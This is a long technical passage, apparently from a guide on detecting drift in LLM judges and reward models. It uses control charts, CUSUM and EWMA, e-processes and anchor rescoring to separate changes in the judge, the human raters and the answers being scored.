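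The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples with these creatures in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and describes a feedback loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training examples that make the habit more common. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward signal.

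In the GPT-4o update, changes that had each looked beneficial caused problems when combined. The goblins came from a single signal that applied to a small share of outputs. A team therefore needs to audit each reward signal before combining it with others, and also audit the weighted total. It can use the same matched answers for both audits if it records each signal's score separately. To catch habits that spread, the team also needs to sample answers from settings where the signal never applied and compare the frequency of words and phrases with that in an earlier checkpoint.

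## Detecting change with control charts and sequential tests

The software company's weekly checks give different results each time, even if nothing has changed. The judge's average gap might be 0.027 one week and 0.006 the next only because people labelled different answers. Statistical process control is a set of methods for distinguishing this ordinary variation from a real change. Walter Shewhart developed the first control charts for telephone manufacturing in the 1920s, and the same arithmetic works for evaluator scores.

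The team starts with a baseline period when it has good reason to think the evaluator, the raters and the standard all stayed the same. It calculates the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the weekly values in that period and draws limits on either side of the mean. The team treats any later value outside the limits as an alarm and looks for a cause, but does not react to values inside them.

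Adjusting a judge in response to ordinary variation adds more variation. Suppose the company corrects the judge each week by subtracting the gap it measured the week before. If the true gap is constant, the corrected gap contains the sampling error of two weeks instead of one, so its standard deviation rises by 41%. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called this kind of adjustment tampering.

### Average run length

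A control chart's average run length (ARL) is the average number of points plotted before an alarm. A good chart has a long ARL when nothing has changed and a short one after a change.

If a chart judges each point separately and the points are independent, the ARL is 1 divided by the chance that a point falls outside the limits. For normally distributed values and limits at three standard deviations, that chance is 0.27%, so a false alarm comes once in 370 points on average, or about once every seven years with one point a week. Individual runs vary a lot, though, and the chance of a false alarm within the first 39 weeks is 10%.

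If the average then rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new average. The chance of an alarm becomes 2.28% per point and the ARL falls to 44, so a weekly chart takes ten months on average to catch the shift.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the plotted value. If the gaps for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the company labels 200 answers a week, the weekly average has a σ of 0.2/√200 ≈ 0.014. A rise in the average gap from 0.02 to 0.08 is more than four times σ, and the chart would catch it in the first week nearly 90% of the time, but smaller shifts are harder to detect.

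### What to chart

The company could chart four quantities each week. The figures are invented:

| Weekly value | Baseline | σ | Three-sigma limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap on 400 anchors | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.008 to 0.032 |
| Average gap on 200 fresh answers | 0.02 | 0.014 | −0.022 to 0.062 |
| Share of 200 answers on which two raters agree | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Standard deviation of the judge's scores on 2,000 answers | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.238 to 0.262 |

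The control limits for the anchors are narrow because only the judge's noise moves their average from week to week. A drop in agreement among the raters gives some warning that the labels have become less reliable.

A chart of average scores needs to be read together with a chart of their spread, because the spread can change while the average stays the same. If the judge starts giving almost every answer between 0.6 and 0.8, its average may stay at 0.72 while the standard deviation falls from 0.25 to below 0.10. An increase in spread can also cause false alarms on the chart of averages. If the weekly averages become 50% more variable, limits that were set at three standard deviations are now at two, and a false alarm comes about every 22 points instead of every 370.

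Average reward is a poor quantity to chart during training because training is supposed to change it, which leaves no stable baseline. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) compared ways of distributing reward over the parts of an answer. Some methods produced much smoother reward curves than others without large differences in the final preference scores, and the paper concludes that raw reward values have limited interpretability.

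The gap between the average reward and true accuracy is better to chart than the reward itself, because it should stay flat in a healthy run even while the reward climbs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model on questions with known answers and logged whether each sampled answer was correct. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. Without an answer key, the team needs human labels to estimate the gap.

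### Three kinds of chart

A Shewhart chart is the kind described so far. It plots each value xₜ and raises an alarm if

xₜ > μ + 3σ or xₜ < μ − 3σ

A Shewhart chart uses only the current point, so five weeks in a row at two standard deviations above average cause no alarm. Teams sometimes add rules about runs of points on one side of the average, but these produce many more false alarms.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average that gives recent weeks more weight:

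Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = μ

with limits at μ ± Lσ√( (λ/(2 − λ)) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ) )

With λ = 0.2, the current week has a weight of 20%, the previous week 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. A common choice of L for this λ is 2.938, which makes the limits settle at about 0.98σ from the baseline after the first few weeks. These limits are closer to the baseline than a Shewhart chart's because the running average varies less than the single values.

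The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations from the baseline. The team first standardises each value as zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ and then keeps two sums, both starting at zero:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

A two-sided CUSUM chart keeps two running sums. The first grows when values exceed the target by more than k, and the second grows when they fall below it by more than k. An alarm goes off when either sum exceeds h. The usual settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, both measured in standard deviations.

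The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. According to Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best k is half the size of the shift the team most needs to catch. With this k, the sum rises when a value is more than halfway from the old average to the shifted one, which is evidence for the shift, and falls when the value is less than halfway.

### One series on three charts

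Suppose the company's fresh-sample gap has a baseline of 0.02 and a σ of 0.014. In week 7 the true gap doubles to 0.04, although nobody knows this yet:

| Week | Measured gap | z | C⁺ | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.006 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.013 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.013 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.019 |
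| 7 | 0.041 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 0.055 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| 11 | 0.041 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 0.041 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.034 |

The Shewhart chart raises no alarm because the largest gap, 0.055, is below the limit of 0.062. The CUSUM passes its limit of 5 in week 12, the sixth week after the change. The EWMA also crosses its limit in week 12, reaching 0.0342 against a limit of 0.0337.

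The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero in week 6, so the shift probably began around week 7. The average gap since then is

0.02 + 0.014 × (0.5 + 5.5/6) ≈ 0.040

In this example the estimate happens to be exact. It will usually be somewhat too high when the alarm comes early, because an early alarm tends to follow a run of unusually high values.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, analyzes a similar simulated series with a shift of about 1.3σ. The Shewhart chart again did not detect the shift over eight points. The CUSUM detected it at the fifth point after the shift and the EWMA at the third, so neither is always faster.

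### Comparing the run lengths

The same chapter calculates average run lengths for shifts of different sizes:

| Shift in the average | Shewhart, three-sigma limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a one-standard-deviation shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, so many factories run both.

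The CUSUM figures are easy to check with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For one of the two sums,

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166

A one-sigma shift gives Δ = 0.5 and an ARL of 10.3. With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the ARL is about 938 for each sum. Since either of the two sums can raise a false alarm, the ARL of the whole chart is half that, or about 469.

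After a repair, the team can start both sums at h/2 instead of zero to detect sooner if the repair didn't work. In the textbook chapter's figures, this lowers the ARL for a remaining one-sigma shift from 10.4 to 6.35, and the false-alarm ARL only from 465 to 430.

### How the charts go wrong

These run lengths assume independent points and a known baseline. Evaluator scores often violate both assumptions.

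Successive weeks are correlated when the same few raters stay for a month or two, because an unusually strict group affects several points in a row. Suppose each week's deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous week's, and the correlation halves with each further week. The EWMA's standard deviation is then 1.53 times what the formula assumes, so limits set at 2.94 standard deviations are really at 1.92. An unchanged process has a 5.5% chance of being outside them in any given week, instead of the intended 0.33%. Charting a rolling four-week average creates the same problem, because neighbouring points share three weeks of data.

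*EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) calculated that correlation can have a large effect on run lengths. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found the EWMA chart's detection of shifts fairly robust. The two results may be compatible, since a chart with limits that are too narrow still catches real shifts but also raises many false alarms. One remedy is to predict each point from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors. But Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts*, notes that a Shewhart chart of these errors sometimes detects shifts less well than charts of the original values, and examines an EWMA chart with limits adjusted for the correlation. For most teams, the simplest fix is to calculate σ from a long run of weekly values and widen the limits.

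A short baseline causes false alarms too. With eight baseline weeks, the estimate of σ is typically off by about a quarter. If it is 25% too low, a three-sigma Shewhart chart gives a false alarm every 41 weeks instead of every 370. The estimated average is typically off by 0.35σ, and a CUSUM adds up this error every week. That error alone cuts its false-alarm ARL from 465 weeks to about 78.

Even 100 baseline points leave a noticeable error. In the textbook chapter's simulated example, the team would have to raise the EWMA's L from 2.938 to 3.384 to be 90% sure of a false-alarm ARL of at least 465. The company can't wait two years to collect 100 weekly points. For the anchors, it can have the judge rescore the set many times in the first week, although this misses variation that appears only between weeks. For the fresh sample, it can calculate the weekly average's σ from the standard deviation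 of the individual gaps, as 0.2/√200, or about 0.014. If the weekly averages vary by much more than that, something else is changing from week to week, such as the mix of raters or topics.

A change in the mix of prompts can look like a change in the judge. Suppose the average gap is 0 on billing questions and 0.05 on installation questions. If installation questions rise from 40% to 80% of the total after a new release in January, and billing questions make up the rest, the overall gap rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the same shift as in the worked series. Weighting the topics by fixed shares prevents this shift. If the pattern repeats every year, the team can also model it and chart what remains, as Lee and von Davier (2013) did for a language test in *Monitoring Scale Scores over Time via Quality Control Charts*.

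A third approach is to monitor the calibration curve instead of the overall average. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, developed a CUSUM for medical risk models that checks whether patients with a given predicted risk still have the expected outcomes. An influx of high-risk patients doesn't count as a fault if their outcomes match the predictions. The alarm limit changes over time to allow for an uncertain baseline and shifting inputs. They applied the method to a risk model during the COVID-19 pandemic. The equivalent for a judge is to check whether answers it scores 0.8 still get the same average rating from people.

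### Running many charts at once

If the company charts four criteria for each of ten topics, it has 40 charts. With independent three-sigma Shewhart charts, it can expect a false alarm about every nine weeks. Widening the limits to four sigma reduces false alarms to one every 395 weeks, but the average delay in catching a one-sigma shift on a single chart grows from 44 weeks to about 740.

A CUSUM handles this much better. Raising h from 5 to 8.7 gives the 40 charts together a false-alarm ARL of about 480 weeks and increases the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift only from about 10 weeks to 18. This is because the false-alarm ARL grows roughly exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

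A single overall chart avoids the problem but can hide local changes. In a simulation by Li, answers got worse in one topic on a criterion where the weaker judge couldn't detect the fault. Separate monitors for each topic detected the mild version of this change, but a monitor that pooled all the topics never did, even when it sent 30% of the answers to a stronger judge. Landesberg and Narayan suggest running CUSUM or EWMA charts on the errors that remain after calibration and limiting the share of alarms that are false across anchors, as the Benjamini-Hochberg method aims to do.

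### Repeated testing

If a team without control charts runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level on each week's scores, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent weekly samples is 64%. If the team instead tests all the data collected so far each time, the chance is lower because the tests share data, but it is still about 25% after 20 equally spaced tests and approaches 100% as testing continues. Li found that retesting a rolling window after every new score produced false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

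A three-sigma chart is also a repeated test, with a much stricter threshold. It has a 13% chance of a false alarm within a year and about 50% within five years. That is acceptable for a team that can investigate an occasional false alarm with little effort. If an alarm would stop a training run or delay a release, the team may prefer to limit the chance of ever getting a false one.

### Building an e-process

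An e-process provides this kind of limit. It works like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so a large profit is evidence of a change. Li uses this method on anchors, and the version below differs only in the scale of the numbers.

The company first has the judge score all the anchors and finds an average gap of 0.02. From then on, it regularly draws one anchor at random and has the current judge rescore it. To test whether the judge has become more lenient, it starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each rescoring by

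e = 1 + b × (gap − 0.02)

where b is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap is still 0.02 and the average of e is 1, so the game is fair. The company must choose b before it sees the new score. For scores from 0 to 1, the gap can't be below −1, so keeping b between 0 and 0.98 ensures that the wealth never becomes negative. With b = 0.5, five rescored anchors might give:

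| Anchor | Gap | e | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 1.26 |

The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05, that is 20. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, guarantees that if nothing has changed,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and plans to stop on reaching 20. In a fair game, the gambler's average wealth at the end can't exceed 1. The gambler can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because more frequent wins would alone bring the average above 1. This means the company can check the wealth after every anchor, for as long as it likes, and its total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

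To detect a harsher judge as well, the company runs a second process with the sign reversed and raises both thresholds to 40. Li monitors R criteria in both directions and sets the threshold at 2R/α, which is 360 for nine criteria. Because wealth grows exponentially after a real change, reaching 360 takes only about 60% longer than reaching 40.

If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.06 and single gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, wealth takes about 150 rescorings to reach 40 with b = 0.5, and about 95 with b = 0.98. A single planned test at the same significance level would need 87 anchors for 80% power. But larger bets lose more wealth while the judge is unchanged. After 300 such rescorings, wealth is typically about 0.22 with b = 0.5 and 0.002 with b = 0.98, and it has to recover from that loss before a later change can cause an alarm.

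Li's solution is to set each bet by dividing the average deviation so far by the average squared deviation. If past gaps have stayed close to the baseline, the bet is close to zero and can lose very little. If they have been above it, the bet grows. Early bets can be erratic. After the five anchors in the table, the formula gives 0.10/0.03 = 3.3, so the next bet would be the maximum of 0.98.

The guarantee requires the right baseline, but not a normal distribution. Even a permanent difference from 0.02 that is too small to matter will eventually cause an alarm. Li's monitor for the product's quality deals with this by testing whether the average has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. Seasonal changes can trigger an e-process on fresh answers, just as they trigger a control chart, because they do change the average gap.

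### The cost in speed

CUSUM charts and e-processes are closely related. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives the CUSUM from a sequential test that compares how probable the data are with and without a shift. For a normally distributed z and a shift of one σ, the ratio of these probabilities is e^(z − 0.5). Its average is 1 when nothing has changed, so it can serve as a bet. Its logarithm, z − 0.5, is what the CUSUM adds each week when k = 0.5.

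The CUSUM differs in that it never falls below zero, which in the betting picture means resetting the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it drops below that. Without these resets, a gambler betting on the weekly gaps would have 0.03 left after the six quiet weeks. The next six weeks multiply that by about 245, but the wealth in week 12 is still only 7.4. If the following gaps were also 0.041, it would pass 40 in week 14, two weeks after the CUSUM's alarm. The resets make the CUSUM's alarm come earlier here, but they also remove the guarantee, because the CUSUM will always raise a false alarm eventually.

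The delay grows with the length of the quiet period unless the bets adapt. A team can also limit the delay by starting a new e-process each quarter with α = 1.25%, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in any year at or below 5%. When monitoring for change in one direction, each new process then has to reach 80 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. A team might use a CUSUM for alarms that lead to an inspection and an e-process for those that automatically block a release.

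### Charts in educational testing

Testing organisations have studied control charts for both human raters and automated scorers. In *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*, Omar traces process control in educational measurement back to 1999, when researchers had tried only the CUSUM. Omar added Shewhart charts for the average and the standard deviation of ratings.

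Lee and von Davier used data from 71 administrations of a large, high-stakes language test. They combined Shewhart and CUSUM charts with seasonal adjustment, checks for correlation between test dates, and models for locating abrupt shifts. They tested the methods by manipulating the real data, which can show whether a method finds a change of known size but not how often such changes happen in practice.

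ETS also studied the scoring itself. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) investigated several ways to monitor essay scores from people and from e-rater, ETS's automated essay scorer, with the aim of developing a standard procedure for finding and correcting changes in severity across testing programmes. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) used Shewhart charts and other statistics to monitor how human raters and the SpeechRater scoring system scored spoken answers.

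In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) used e-rater scores to check human scoring of the GRE's writing section. They concluded that tracking the difference between the two over time helps keep the meaning of the scores consistent. An AI team could do something similar with a frozen judge whose weights it stores itself. If the average human score moves relative to the judge's while the answers remain similar, the raters may have changed. If the answers have also changed, the judge's scores may match human scores less well on the new answers.

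The summaries of these studies describe methods and agreement between scorers, but none mentions a fault that a chart caught during live scoring. The studies are good evidence that large testing programmes can run such charts on human and machine scores together, but they provide much less evidence about how many real problems the charts find, or how early.

### Charts in AI development

Control charts for AI evaluators, such as those Landesberg and Narayan suggest, have so far mostly been recommended rather than used. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out that rescoring a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases can reveal changes in an LLM judge. They also want reports on medical judges to include the alarm thresholds, which changes monitoring can detect, and how quickly. The survey by Liu and colleagues recommends tracking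 reward models' score distributions and disagreement between verifiers, but doesn't specify a chart or a limit.

Practice seems to lag well behind. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies and found none that assessed whether the judge stayed stable over time. Only one had reached production, so most of the teams had no long series of scores to chart.

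Published training runs often include curves without alarm limits. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, plots the training reward, the average answer length, and the reward model's score on a separate set of prompts every five steps. The separate prompts help show whether the gains carry over to other questions, but the same reward model scores both sets, so a fault in it can raise both curves.

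*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by adjusting training automatically when a measure of drift crosses a threshold. The controller stayed inactive during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Without the controller, the win rate of the run with the larger reward model fell by 8.1 percentage points on a standard benchmark between the second and fifth epochs. The threshold serves as an alarm limit, although crossing it triggers an immediate correction instead of a search for the cause.

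Netflix's weekly check of its judges is the nearest equivalent in a deployed product, but it sets its limit from the spread among that week's raters. It would never flag a judge that slowly became more lenient but stayed within that spread, whereas a CUSUM of the judge's weekly gap from the raters could.

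## Identifying whether the evaluator, the answers or the raters changed

An alarm tells a team that a score has moved, but not why. Suppose the judge's average at the software company falls from 0.72 to 0.69. If the assistant's answers got worse, the company should consider going back to the previous version. If the judge became stricter, going back would remove a version that did nothing wrong. Three measurements help to separate the possible causes:

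1. The current judge rescores the anchors.
2. The current raters rescore the anchors blindly, without knowing which answers are anchors or how anyone scored them before.
3. The judge and the raters score the same fresh sample of current answers.

The third measurement gives both the gap and the average human label. This table lists the changes since the baseline for seven invented cases, where 0 means a change within normal noise:

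| What happened | Judge on anchors | Raters on anchors | Gap on fresh sample | Human average on fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge became more lenient | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 | 0 |
| The raters became stricter | 0 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Raters and judge both received a looser standard | +0.06 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Agreement loss | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | 0 |
| The answers got worse | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
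| The judge became more lenient and the answers got worse | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| The judge became stricter, but overrates the new answers | −0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a team retuned the judge to match the raters without checking what caused the gap between their scores, it would make the judge too strict whenever the raters had become stricter.

Different causes can produce the same numbers. If only the raters were given a stricter standard, the result looks like the second row, and if the raters and judge both became lenient at the same time, it looks like the third. To tell these causes apart, the team has to check its records of guideline versions or ask some raters to rescore anchors under the old guidelines. The fifth row could also mean that the questions got harder. To check this, the team can have the previous checkpoint answer this week's questions and ask raters to compare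 the two sets of answers blindly.

### Working out a mixed case

When several things change at once, the team can separate them with two formulas:

agreement loss = change in fresh gap − change in judge on anchors + change in raters on anchors

change in quality = change in fresh human average − change in raters on anchors

Suppose the company's judge now scores the anchors 0.04 lower and its raters score them 0.03 higher. On fresh answers, the gap has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01 and the human average from 0.70 to 0.68. The agreement loss is −0.01 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.06, and the change in quality is −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. The gap looked healthy only because the judge became stricter and the raters more lenient, which hid that the judge overrates the new answers. Quality also fell by more than either the judge's or the raters' average score did.

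These estimates are noisy because each combines several measurements. Suppose people label 200 fresh answers and rescore 200 anchors, and both the gaps and the raters' changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. Even with a well-established baseline, the margin of error is about ±0.04 for the agreement loss and slightly larger for quality, so a fall in quality of 0.05 is barely distinguishable from no change. The same raters should label the fresh answers and rescore the anchors in the same sessions, because their strictness then cancels out of both formulas.

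The way the team chose its anchors can distort the raters' results, as it can in trend scoring. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) found that reweighting the scores corrects the expected values of the agreement rate and the t-statistic, but that the usual significance tests may still not apply.

Rescoring with the judge is much cheaper, and a few anchors are often enough to detect a version change. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had different versions of LLM judges score the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. If a school had made this switch between two equally good groups of students, the second group would have appeared much worse. Rescoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version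 changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

### When anchors misstate the size of the change

Both formulas assume that a shift on the anchors is the same size as the shift on current answers. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of several judges score 48 anchors and a larger pool of machine-learning research proposals. They measured the shifts in standard deviations of the scores:

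| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on the larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

The anchors gave a good estimate for Qwen, but overstated the shift for Gemma and understated it for GPT. For the open models, Zhang and Yang used a separate standard deviation for each set, so a difference in spread may explain part of the mismatch. Gemma's average shift also depended on which proposals were in the set, because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A team that subtracted the average anchor shift from its fresh sample would mistake the remaining difference for agreement loss or hide a real loss.

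The best solution is to have both the old and new judges score the fresh sample, which directly measures the evaluator change on current answers. This works only while the old judge is still available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the data collection, so the study has no English scores from that judge.

The team can also miss the most serious fault if it compares only averages. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, scores became more lenient by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But the new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, so it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read a few might not have noticed anything wrong. The team should therefore compare the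 spread and order of the anchor scores as well as their average. A judge's ranking varies a little between runs, so the team also needs to know how much the order changes when the same version scores the anchors twice.

### Li's study of automatic attribution

Li's *Who Drifted* automates part of this diagnosis by using anchors to determine whether an alarm came from a changed judge or a worse product. The method does not collect new human labels, so it can't detect a change in the raters.

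Li built simulated streams from two datasets, HelpSteer2, which contains assistant answers, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. In each run, 1,200 items arrive one after another, and any change begins at item 300. Two monitors run at once:

- The main monitor looks for a worse product. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every item, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30%. The monitor combines the two sets of scores with prediction-powered inference and raises an alarm if quality falls too far on any criterion in any topic.
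- The anchor monitor looks for a changed judge. After every fifth item, the strong judge rescores one of 200 anchors, and an e-process accumulates evidence that its gap from the human labels has moved.

A stricter judge can set off both monitors because it gives lower scores to both current items and anchors. Li therefore waits for a guard window of W items after a main alarm. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within the window, the verdict is "judge". If the window ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", meaning the product. If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".

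Suppose W is 300 items and the main alarm comes at item 700. An anchor alarm at item 900 leads to the verdict "judge", but one at item 1,050 misses the cutoff at item 1,000, so the team blames the product. When the judge changes, the anchor alarm therefore has to come before the main alarm or at most W items after it.

### What Li found

Li first tested a real version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors detected it in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The median delay was about 500 items on the answers and 555 on the summaries. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, detection fell to 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

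No run blamed the product for the version change, but this was an easy test of attribution. The new version was more lenient, and the main monitor looks only for falling scores, so the change could not have set it off. The stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it pushed the main monitor towards a false alarm. Li ran it 120 times on each dataset, and in half of the runs the product got worse as well. The table gives the number of runs in which the method blamed the product alone:

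| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The method did better on summaries because the strict prompt lowered those scores more, so the anchors reacted sooner. A wider window reduced the errors without making false "judge" verdicts more common, but the team has to wait longer before it can attribute a change to the product. The software company's judge scores 2,000 answers a week, so 300 items take about a day.

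The method usually identified the wrong cause when it had too few anchors and rescored them too rarely. Li tested this by lowering all of the strong judge's scores by 0.25, adding some noise and setting the guard window to 50 items. With 200 anchors and a rescoring every five items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in none of 120 runs on assistant answers and 6 of 120 on summaries. With 50 anchors and a rescoring every 20 items, it did so in 98 and 112 runs, respectively, though it still detected a change in every one of these runs.

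The rate of rescoring explains most of the delay. With the fast anchors, detecting the shift on assistant answers took a median of 120 items, or 24 rescorings. With the slow anchors, it took 420 items, or 21 rescorings. Detection required about the same amount of evidence in both cases, but collecting it took more than three times as long with the slow anchors. If a team makes its main monitor more sensitive, it also has to rescore anchors more often or widen the guard window.

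Li also compared the e-process with two other detectors on the same anchor scores. One is the z-test repeated on a rolling window. The other, Page-Hinkley, adds up deviations much as a CUSUM does, and Li set its alarm threshold using 60 separate unchanged streams. These are the results for assistant answers:

| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | Version change detected | Strict prompt detected |
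|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The repeated z-test reacted fastest, but 16 of its 60 alarms came before anything had changed. The e-process's 97% is consistent with the 60 detections above if two of those alarms also came too early. On summaries, the z-test raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams. Page-Hinkley did better on summaries, detecting the version change in 40% of runs and the strict prompt in all of them. The comparison doesn't include a CUSUM or EWMA chart tuned to a chosen shift, so it is weak evidence against control charts in general.

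The full method costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the strong judge's sample for about 30, and the anchors for about 20. A cheaper setup costs 21% but misses most cases where the product got worse. The full method detected a worse product in 56 of 60 runs on summaries but only 41 of 60 on assistant answers. The cost figures cover only the judges' computing, not the human labels.

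When the judge and the product change together, Li's method is meant to return the verdict "judge", because the strong judge's scores are no longer reliable enough to assess the product. The team then needs fresh human labels to find out whether quality also fell. The anchor monitor also combines all topics, so it is less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as code.

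### What the anchors can't detect

Li's verdicts rely on the fact that only noise or a changed judge can move the anchor scores, where "judge" includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the code that extracts the score. An anchor alarm is therefore good evidence that some part of the judge changed, although the change may be deliberate, such as a revised standard in the prompt.

Stable anchor scores don't prove that the judge is still accurate, because the anchors contain no new kinds of answer. None of the three verdicts in Li's method indicates agreement loss. If the judge overrates the assistant's new style, scores rise, neither monitor raises an alarm, and the verdict is "none". If it underrates the new style, the main monitor may raise an alarm while the anchors stay stable. The verdict is then "system", even if people like the new answers as much as the old ones.

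Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this kind of loss with judges that did not change. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer, generated by older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B. They tested the judges on answers from stronger models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. On competition mathematics, judges built from every combination of three base models and three training methods were less accurate on the stronger models' answers. An anchor set made from the older models' answers would have given the same result throughout. Changes in human raters can't explain the loss either, because the questions had known correct answers.

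The drop may be partly because the stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot. But retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers raised their accuracy on such answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. At least the part of the drop that retraining reversed came from the judges' original training data.

Adding recent answers to the anchor set reduces the blind spot, but only for styles that existed when people labelled those answers. During training, the policy may develop a new style within days.

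The literature uses "judge drift" for two different problems. Li uses it for a judge that scores the same answers differently. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), a framework for updating judges' prompts, uses it for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the cases it evaluates have changed. A report of "no judge drift" based on anchors can be correct in Li's sense even if the judge now agrees much less with people on new cases. Anyone reading such a report should check whether the team rescored old answers or compared the judge with people on new ones.

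### Adjusting the raters and the judge separately

Even if the team knows what caused the gap, training the raters to agree with the judge while tuning the judge to agree with the raters can move both away from the standard. The size of the gap may not reveal this.

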